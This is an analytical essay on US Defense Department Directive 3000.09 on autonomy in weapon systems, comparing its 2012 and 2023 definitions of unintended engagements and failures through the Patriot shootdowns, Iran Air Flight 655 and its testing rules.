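# Unintended engagements, failures and escalation in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2012 to 2026

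## What Directive 3000.09 is and why it was written

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on weapons that carry out some or all of an attack without a person guiding them. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first issue on 21 November 2012. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The department reissued the directive in full on 25 January 2023, with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary.

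The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. It also sets guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are, roughly, attacks on people or things that nobody meant to hit. The 2023 version opens with the same two purposes.

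### An internal order

A directive is an order from the department's leadership to the department itself. Directive 3000.09 binds every office in the department, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations), the inspector general and the defense agencies. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, allied armed forces or weapons manufacturers. The rules affect a manufacturer only because its customer has to satisfy them. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the reissued text, Paul Scharre (2023) described the directive as guidance to the department's own components on what they need to do about autonomy in weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 text and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

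The directive is not a statute, because Congress never voted on it. Some of its contents would bind American forces even without it, because they repeat obligations under the law of war and US treaties. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, went further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) and called the directive's requirements an aggregation of those that every weapon already has to meet. The directive's main addition to those requirements is an extra approval by senior officials for certain autonomous weapons, which rests on the department's own authority. In 2026 the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill included a clause that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

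### Three classes of weapon

The directive divides weapons into semi-autonomous and autonomous ones, with operator-supervised weapons as a subset of the autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on what the operator decides and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. Scharre defended this approach in an interview, Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021). He said people tend to call a machine autonomous until they can see how it works, then decide it is merely automated. A definition based on machine intelligence would keep changing as technology did, so whether a weapon selects its own targets is a more stable test.

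A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, Scharre gave the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile as an example. A pilot who knows of an enemy radar launches the missile, which senses the radar's signal and steers itself to it. The pilot can't control the missile after launch, but it still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the radar. For "fire and forget" weapons of this kind, the definition requires crews to follow launch procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

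An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy drone, which attacks radars, is one. An operator can launch it without knowing where any radar is, expecting that some will turn up in an area. The drone circles, checks the emissions it detects against a stored library, and dives on a match. Scharre put its time in the air at up to two and a half hours. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives up to nine, and adds that the manufacturer openly acknowledges the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. In the 1980s the US Navy had a comparable weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew a search pattern over the horizon looking for Soviet ships. It left service in the 1990s. Navy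 people told Scharre that they had struggled to say when anyone would fire an expensive missile at ships whose position was unknown.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 directive) also picks its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that protects ships, has been in service since 1980. A person normally controls it. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun fires at anything that matches set speeds, altitudes and radar signatures. Horowitz noted that the Navy has recently relied on it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In the Metis interview, Scharre said that at least thirty countries have supervised defensive weapons.

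The boundaries between these classes are less clear than the examples suggest. Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case between the two. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

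A weapon's hardware also does not determine whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security observed that, if so, a potentially autonomous weapon is being used as a semi-autonomous one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

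Weapons in every class must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre noted in 2023 that this phrase had not changed. Neither version of the directive defines it, and the vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon.

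Many readers have misread the phrase as a ban on autonomous weapons, or as a rule that a "human in the loop" must approve each shot. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, Horowitz wrote, and his office left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. Even people whose work depended on the policy misunderstood it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force against people. Allen, writing for CSIS, called Pelini "simply wrong" and pointed out that the policy allowed this kind of defensive autonomy and exempted it from the extra senior approval.

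Horowitz used two cases to explain what the standard requires. In the first, a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator fires a future air-to-air missile whose seeker uses artificial intelligence to find a target after launch. Enemy jamming cuts off all contact, so nobody can overrule the missile once it is fired. For Horowitz, the commander's and operator's decisions are the human judgment, just as they are with today's radar-guided missiles. His second, harder case is an uncrewed aircraft with orders to find and shoot down enemy bombers in a war zone. He places the judgment there in the commander's decision to authorize force and send the aircraft on that mission, and that decision has to cover every missile the aircraft then fires.

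This reading fits weapons that navies and air forces have used for decades, whereas a rule of continuous control would not. But the phrase alone settles few arguments, because two officials could apply it honestly to the same aircraft and disagree. Scharre conceded a similar point in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), saying that the directive gives the department a process for thinking such weapons through but does not answer the overarching policy question.

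### What the directive covers and excludes

The directive's scope clause includes a weapon's design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether by bullets and explosives or by non-kinetic means such as some forms of electronic attack. Horowitz has argued that nothing in it regulates research, prototyping or experiments. His argument fits the senior approval, which starts only at formal development, better than the directive as a whole, because the scope clause includes design and testing.

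Several things fall outside it:

- autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- in the 2023 directive only, autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an unguided bomb doesn't select targets and an unarmed drone can't fire on them. The cyber exclusion matters more because it leaves out the domain where, as Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience, machines can interact in milliseconds.

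The clause added in 2023 is harder to interpret. Armed forces increasingly use software that merges sensor feeds and proposes targets, and the directive may not cover that software if only the drone or the missile counts as a weapon system. After a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the department should treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security likewise found it unclear how the directive would treat AI agents that help plan attacks. The clause comes with no examples, and the glossary refers readers to a separate department dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

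### How the 2012 text came about

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military deployed thousands of air and ground robots for surveillance and bomb disposal, with little advance planning. Scharre saw them there as a soldier before becoming a civilian policy analyst at the Pentagon. In a later Carnegie Council podcast, he recalled that around 2009 officials were drawing up roadmaps for undersea, ground and air robots to do everything from logistics to evacuating the wounded. Officials assumed the robots would become more autonomous over time, though what that meant was "very fuzzy". Some of the machines carried weapons, and people began to ask how much autonomy they were comfortable giving those.

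A remotely operated aircraft depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, so somebody has to decide in advance what the aircraft will do if that happens. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses contact must not start selecting targets that no authorized operator had chosen. The department also faced pressure to move faster from the Defense Science Board, which advises it. In the summer of 2012 the board urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the directive came out.

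Scharre's working group had to give the department a way to approve or reject weapons that mostly did not exist yet. It produced definitions, testing rules and an approval process, but set no fixed limit on how autonomous a weapon may be. Carter signed the directive two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released a report on autonomous weapons. That report can hardly have prompted the directive, because two days is too short to write and clear one.

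Scharre was recalling events from some fifteen years earlier, and he describes a general unease more than a precise assignment. The department describes the purpose more narrowly. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the policy exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons, if it needs them, "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". Both accounts concern the weapon and the people in charge of it. The 2012 directive mentions the adversary chiefly as someone who might jam, deceive or hack the system.

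### Dangers that need no malfunction

Autonomous weapons might also escalate a conflict while working exactly as designed. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first. A flash war would be a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" on Wall Street, when trading programs interacted in ways nobody had expected. Trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, as armed forces would. Regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast, but Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that in war "there is no referee to call time-out".

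In a flash war, two countries could end up fighting a larger war than either had chosen, even if each weapon hit only what its commander wanted it to hit. No system would have failed and no engagement would have been unintended. A policy that describes the danger as failure leading to unintended engagements may or may not cover this case. Whether Directive 3000.09 does depends on which dangers its text names and which it leaves out.

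## How the directive defines "unintended engagement" and "failure"

The directive's glossary defines "unintended engagement" and "failure". A failure is, roughly, when a weapon system does not work as it should. The Department of Defense wrote both definitions in 2012, and a 2017 reissue made no substantive change to the policy. In 2023 the department replaced a few words in the definition of unintended engagement and added a long sentence to the definition of failure.

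| Element | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | "human operators" | "commanders or operators" |
| What the force does | Force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects outside the intended targets | Force "against" such persons or objects |
| Collateral damage | Counts if it goes beyond the law of war, rules of engagement and commander's intent | Unchanged |
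| What a failure is | Actual or perceived loss of intended function, or inability to perform as intended or designed | Unchanged |
| Causes of failure | Open list, from human error to enemy action | Same list, one phrase reworded |
| What "minimizing" failure means | No definition | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission |

### Whose intention counts

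Under the 2012 definition, an engagement is unintended if force damages people or things that the "human operators" had not meant US forces to attack. The 2023 directive adds commanders and drops the word "human". Dropping "human" doesn't change the meaning, because both glossaries define an operator as a person.

The addition of commanders to the definition matters most for weapons that pick their own targets. An operator who launches a radar-hunting drone into an area may have no particular radar in mind, so it is hard to say whether the operator "intended" the one it hits. The commander who ordered the mission had a definite aim, such as destroying enemy air-defense radars along a stretch of coast, and the result can be compared with that aim. Horowitz placed the human judgment over such weapons in the commander's decision, and the 2023 definition counts the commander's intention as well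 as the operator's. The 2012 entry mentioned the commander only in its clause on collateral damage.

The new wording has its own ambiguity when a commander and an operator intend different things. For example, a commander might put a bridge off limits, and an operator who never got the message might fire a missile at it. The strike would be an unintended engagement if the definition requires only one of them not to have intended it, but not if it requires both. The 2012 wording was clear but odd on this point. Read literally, it excluded the strike because the operator meant to hit the bridge.

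### From "resulting in damage to" to "against"

In its review of the reissue, Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the word "against" narrows the definition. On its reading, the policy would still seek to avoid a weapon that targeted a civilian, but no longer one that harmed civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term to cover anything the weapon targeted that "wasn't designed to be targeted".

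The official has a point about shots that miss. Janes reported from the Navy's investigation that on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. A near miss damages nothing, so it would not be an unintended engagement under the 2012 wording, but it would be under the 2023 wording because the crew used force against the jet. The 2023 wording is better suited to a policy meant to catch faults before they kill people.

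Human Rights Watch has a point about harm to bystanders, but its review overstates it. The review's quotation of the new definition stops before the clause on collateral damage, which remains in the directive. Damage to things that nobody aimed at therefore still counts once it exceeds the permitted level. The new definition does exclude damage below that level. Read literally, the 2012 entry could have covered a missile that struck the right command post and broke windows across the street, though hardly anyone would call that an unintended engagement. It is less clear whether collateral damage includes indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts its power, and neither glossary defines the term.

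The permitted level of collateral damage depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Because the directive joins these standards with "and", the natural reading is that damage has to be consistent with all three, so the strictest one sets the limit. If a commander wants a town's water tower left standing, for example, damage to the tower could be lawful and still make the engagement unintended.

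### What counts as a failure

The directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Because a failure may be only perceived, a crew that wrongly believes its radar has broken is dealing with a failure in the directive's sense. Because the definition covers intent as well as design, a weapon can follow its software exactly and still fail if the software does not do what people wanted.

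Both issues then give the same twelve or so causes of failure. Human error, poor interaction between people and machine, malfunctions and coding errors arise on the American side. Communications may degrade for any number of reasons. Half of the list concerns the enemy, who may attack the software, infiltrate the supply chain, jam signals, deploy decoys, "spoof" a sensor by feeding it false signals, or take some other countermeasure. The last item is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", and the list is explicitly incomplete. The only edit in 2023 changed "human-machine interaction failures" to "faulty human-machine interaction", so the definition no longer lists a type of failure as a cause of failure.

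This list seems to cover nearly every possible cause of a mishap. The definition is limited instead by its requirement that "the system" lose some function or prove unable to perform. Neither glossary specifies whether the system includes its operators. If it does, an operator's misreading of a screen is itself a failure, but if not, the misreading matters only when it stops the machine from doing its job.

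### "Acceptable levels"

The sentence added in 2023 says that minimizing the probability and consequences of failure means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still accomplishes its mission. Minimizing does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The department wrote this down because to minimize something ordinarily means to make it as small as possible, and the surest way to avoid hitting the wrong target is never to fire. A tester who read the 2012 wording literally could have used it against any weapon. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, took the sentence to mean that nobody expects zero failures. Human Rights Watch objected that never engaging might be right for a weapon that targets people or works without meaningful human control, which is an argument for banning such weapons.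 The directive does not ban them.

The sentence doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who accepts it. Under the other entry, an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so the directive allows for an acceptable level of unacceptable damage. This would make sense if "acceptable" refers to how often such events happen across many uses of a weapon and "unacceptable" to the harm done in one of them, but the text doesn't draw that distinction.

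The directive treats a wrongful shot as a risk to reduce, but a wrongful failure to shoot as a shortfall in performance. If a Phalanx gun does not fire at an incoming missile, sailors may die, just as they may if it fires wrongly. The gun has failed, because it could not do what its crew needed. But it used no force, so there was no unintended engagement, and unintended engagements are the only measure of success in the 2023 sentence. The sentence covers this failure only through the words "while meeting mission objectives", since a gun that leaves its ship undefended does not meet them.

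In practice, reducing one of these errors increases the other. If engineers loosen the criteria a weapon uses to recognize a threat, it will miss fewer real missiles but fire at more things that are not missiles. The 2023 sentence permits this trade-off without specifying how many more mistaken shots are acceptable for each additional missile recognized.

### From cause to consequence

Together, the two definitions describe a chain of events. For example, jamming cuts the link to a drone (cause). The drone can no longer receive an order to call off its attack (failure). It strikes a convoy that the drone's commander has just learned is friendly (unintended engagement), and soldiers die (consequence).

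The wording of the chain changed more between the two issues than the definitions did. These counts cover each full text, glossary included:

| Phrase | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "unintended engagement(s)" | 13 | 11 |
| "failure(s)" | 13 | 13 |
| failures "that could lead to unintended engagements" | 9 | 1 |
| "loss of control" | 11 | 0 |
| "unauthorized parties" | 3 | 8 |

The 2012 directive links failure to unintended engagement nearly every time it mentions failure. The 2023 version keeps that link only in the statement of purpose on its first page. Elsewhere the department asks for fewer failures without qualification, which looks broader, but a new glossary sentence narrows the meaning again by equating fewer failures with fewer unintended engagements.

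The directive's definition of an unintended engagement does not require a failure. A strike on the wrong target qualifies whatever caused it. An early summary by the Federation of American Scientists, however, described an unintended engagement as "resulting from such a failure". The link to failure comes from the directive's purpose statement, which addresses failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement without a failure would therefore meet the definition but fall outside the directive's stated purpose.

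The removal of "loss of control" has drawn more comment. The 2012 directive had named two bad outcomes of a failure, unintended engagement and loss of control. Human Rights Watch regretted the deletion because "control" covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to restrain a weapon. It noted that US diplomats had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks. The Pentagon official said the department had removed the phrase "for technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

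That explanation fits the diplomatic argument over "human control" better than it fits the phrase the department deleted. Losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties means somebody has hijacked it, which has little to do with how much judgment a commander exercises. The 2023 directive also keeps the idea in eight passages, which refer to unauthorized parties interfering with a system or its operation, always alongside unintended engagements.

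Interference is broader than takeover, since an enemy can interfere with a drone by corrupting its map without ever steering it. But the 2023 wording is narrower in another way, because it requires an unauthorized party. Eight of the eleven uses of "loss of control" in 2012 did not mention unauthorized parties, so they could cover a runaway weapon. A runaway weapon now counts as a failure, but the directive no longer lists it as a bad outcome in its own right unless it attacks something. The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the 2023 directive repeats, fill part of this gap by calling for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

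Neither glossary defines "consequences", the last link in the chain. The term plainly covers civilian deaths and wrecked aircraft. It might also cover an enemy's retaliation, but only if an unintended engagement provoked it, so a war that spreads while every weapon works as designed falls outside the chain.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three people. Patriot is an air and missile defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. It fires only when an operator authorizes the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Both incidents happened years before the directive, so they are a fair test of whether its definitions fit real events.

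On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer's criteria were very broad because they drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's identification system should have answered an electronic query with a coded "friend" signal, but it had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery could also have tried a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.

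The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring unit. The British inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was autonomous. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused more on generic threats than on recognizing false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

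The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the jet's transponder. The command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

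The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of an unintended engagement under either version of the directive, provided that aiming at a blip on a screen doesn't count as intending to hit whatever the blip turns out to be. It fits the 2023 wording more clearly, because no coalition commander wanted British jets shot down. The crew's compliance with the rules of engagement doesn't change this, because the definition uses those rules only to judge collateral damage.

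Whether the Patriot failed is less obvious. The broken transponder was on the aircraft it shot down, and its classification software worked as programmed. However, the directive's definition of failure uses the phrase "as intended or designed". The Patriot performed as designed, but nobody intended it to classify friendly aircraft as missiles, so it failed in the directive's sense. If the drafters had written only "as designed", the definition would not have covered a large part of this accident.

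The American case is less clear because the published accounts conflict. On 2 April a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's findings that two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The center then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

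Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, offered an explanation and a different sequence of events in *Patriot Wars*. In his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had begun to keep their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. The tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its own seeker, searched for the missile, and found White's jet.

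In Central Command's version, people decided to shoot but misidentified their target, while in Hawley's, nobody decided to shoot. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains what the official summary left out, though he published it fourteen years later. Both versions describe an unintended engagement, but they point to different causes on the directive's list and to different remedies. Better identification might have saved White in Central Command's version, whereas in Hawley's the crews needed a launcher that would not fire on an order to get ready.

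The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that both shootdowns involved a "complex chain of events and failures", often with too little data to establish exact causes. It blamed poor performance by the identification system and a lack of shared information among air defense units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Patriot crews there engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

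The directive does not specify which measure of error an official should use to judge whether a weapon's failures are at "acceptable levels", and for Patriot the possible measures give very different figures. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's rate of firing on its own side "unacceptable" and put it at 18 percent of engagements, or two out of eleven. The same two shootdowns come to about one per 20,000 coalition flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even very improbable errors could be expected to kill someone.

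After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control over the batteries, withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley wrote that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, and that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". The restriction prevented further shootdowns, but it would have left troops exposed if more Iraqi missiles had come, which they did not. Under the sentence added in 2023, minimizing failure does not mean achieving safety by not firing, but the sentence does not stop a commander from imposing such a restriction in a particular war.

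### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. In its case at the International Court of Justice, Iran said 290 passengers and crew were killed. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but Captain Rogers, the commanding officer, decided to fire. Because a person chose the target, the directive would class the missiles as semi-autonomous. Its definitions of "unintended engagement" and "failure" also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

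The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The aircraft came from an airfield that the Iranian military shared with civilians, flew toward the ship and did not answer its warnings. A crew member picked up a military identification code, which the Airbus was not sending, and announced an F-14 fighter. The equipment may have detected another aircraft back at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to adjust its range setting by hand to follow a target.

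Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, as an attacker might. But it was above 13,000 feet, and the ship's data showed it had not been descending. The investigators never satisfactorily explained the mistake. Rogers fired less than five minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The chairman found no culpable conduct aboard and held Iran principally responsible. An inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization was less favorable to the ship, finding that the aircraft's flight profile was consistent with an airliner's and that only one of the ship's challenges was specifically coded for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. The Vincennes also could not listen to the conversation between the Airbus and air traffic control.

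Whether this was an unintended engagement depends on how the intended target is defined. Rogers meant to destroy that particular aircraft, and he did. If the intended target was the aircraft itself, the definition does not apply. If it was what he believed the aircraft to be, an attacking fighter, then he destroyed an airliner he never meant to target.

The department's own usage favors the second reading. After a 2023 strike killed a civilian named Lutfi Hasan Masto, US Central Command (CENTCOM) concluded that its forces had "misidentified the intended Al Qaeda target". The forces had deliberately aimed at Masto, but CENTCOM described the intended target as someone else. The directive's list of causes, which includes decoys, also supports this reading. An operator fooled by a decoy fires at the object on the screen. If that were enough to make the engagement intended, decoys could hardly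 ever cause an unintended one when a person picks the target, and there would be little reason to list them. On this reading, the loss of Flight 655 was an unintended engagement.

The failure is harder to identify, because the chairman concluded that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. The errors lay in how people interpreted the data, and perhaps in the range setting that an operator had to adjust by hand. The directive lists both human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure. The chairman also recommended improving the displays and examining ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If "the system" includes the crew as well as the ship's equipment, it failed, but if it means the equipment alone, the unintended engagement that killed 290 people had no clear failure behind it. The first reading fits the list of causes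 better, but the directive doesn't specify which one applies.

The chairman thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". He also doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. If he was right, removing the errors would not have saved the aircraft, because it would still have been an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in combat, with a few minutes for the crew to decide. His account is open to doubt, since a chairman has reasons to defend a captain and the aviation inquiry found evidence that the crew could have used. But it describes an unintended engagement that better-functioning equipment and fewer mistakes might not have prevented, and a policy aimed at failures does little to address such cases.

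### A spoofed weapon

A hypothetical case tests the part of the list about the enemy. A Harpy-type drone is patrolling a coast, and the enemy places a transmitter that imitates an air-defense radar on a hospital roof. The drone matches the signal to its stored library and dives on the hospital.

The strike is a failure even though every component worked and the drone attacked the signal it was built to attack. Spoofing is a listed cause of failure, and the drone did not do what its users intended, which was to destroy radars. The strike is also an unintended engagement under both versions of the directive, because neither the commander nor the operator meant to target a hospital. It is doubtful that it would also have been a "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" under the 2012 directive, because the enemy never took command of the drone. Under the 2023 directive, it is reasonable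 to call it interference by an unauthorized party, since an outsider decided where the drone would strike.

If the cheap decoy transmitter stands in an empty field, the attack destroys only the transmitter and the drone. The definition still covers it, because the drone used force against an object that nobody meant to target. If the enemy instead disguises a real radar so that the drone flies past it, the drone has failed without engaging anything. The radar survives and may later guide a missile into an American aircraft. The crew's deaths would follow from a failure caused by spoofing, but they would not be consequences of an unintended engagement.

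## What the directive requires so that weapons do not fail

Both versions of the directive require the department to build safeguards into a weapon, test them before troops use it, and maintain them afterward. These requirements cover semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, so they apply to far more weapons than the requirement for extra approval by senior officials. The military services do most of the work, while several Pentagon offices set standards and check the results.

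### Verification and realistic testing

Every weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of its hardware and software. In engineering, verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the job. The Patriot software behind the Tornado shootdown could have passed verification, since it worked as programmed, but it should have failed validation because its criteria were too broad.

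The directive also requires two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, typical crews use the weapon in combat-like conditions. The weapon has to work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", and in 2023 the Department of Defense specified that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore have to try the decoys and jamming that an enemy could plausibly use, but not every trick that is physically possible, so the tests depend on a guess about what an enemy will find practicable.

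Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises from interactions between parts rather than from the design of any one part. For example, each drone in a group might have a rule to leave any target that another drone is attacking. If two drones choose the same target at the same moment, both may leave it, come back, and leave again. The 2012 directive covered emergent behavior only if it came from the effects of complex environments on the weapon. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so it more clearly covers cases like the two drones.

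### Retesting after software changes

A test result holds only for the software version that the testers used, and weapons get new software throughout their service lives. The directive organizes retesting around two terms. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix shows how the system can move from one state to another. A simple radar-hunting drone might have four states and this matrix:

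| From | To standby | To search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | On a launch order | No | No |
| Search | No | – | On a match with a stored radar signal | On low fuel or a lost link |
| Attack | No | No | – | On an abort order |
| Return | On landing | No | No | – |

Suppose an update lets a returning drone attack any radar it passes, so that its warhead doesn't go to waste. It changes only one cell of the matrix, from return to attack, and adds no state. But a searching drone that loses its link switches to the return state, so it may now attack when nobody can call it off. A test of the new feature alone could easily miss this. The directive therefore provides that changes to the matrix "may require" another operational test of the whole weapon. If engineers add a fifth state, such as searching without satellite navigation, testers must find out how the drone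 behaves in it.

In 2012 the Department of Defense required a regression test after any change, to find things that used to work and no longer do. The 2023 version instead calls for the "best-available" methods. It also requires testers to look for new operating states and "other relevant changes", while the 2012 version mentioned only new states and changes to the matrix. The broader wording suits artificial intelligence better, because retraining the drone's signal recognition may change what it attacks without changing any cell in the matrix.

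The 2023 rule on retesting is looser in one respect. The 2012 directive required testing of every new or revised operating state, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, decided only whether to retest the whole weapon. Under the 2023 directive, even a new operating state gets "appropriate and tailored" testing "as directed by" that office. Retesting now depends more on whether the office has the staff to direct it.

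### Tampering, hacking and the operator's screen

Weapons must have anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder to alter a weapon or extract secrets from a captured one. They must also have cybersecurity, and the 2023 directive adds repeated cyber testing during development. Weapons that use AI must withstand spoofing and "adversarial attacks", which are inputs an enemy designs to fool the software.

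The operator's interface has to be understandable to a trained person, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2023 the department added that the interface should indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. On Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, such a display might have saved Lieutenant White by showing that the launchers would fire without a further order.

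Another addition requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. This requirement is hard to meet with a neural network, because its output depends on millions of learned numbers that don't correspond to reasons a person could check. The directive doesn't specify how much explanation is enough.

### Ending an engagement or asking the operator

A weapon has to complete its engagements within the limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version specified only a time limit. The 2023 version adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The geographic limit matters for a drone that circles for hours, because wind or a navigation fault could carry it over a neighboring country before its time ran out.

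The department also changed what a weapon must do if it cannot meet its limit. The 2012 directive required it to terminate the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing, and the 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain". A drone with a jammed link can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, so the 2012 text, read literally, could allow it to continue. The 2023 wording requires it to end the engagement.

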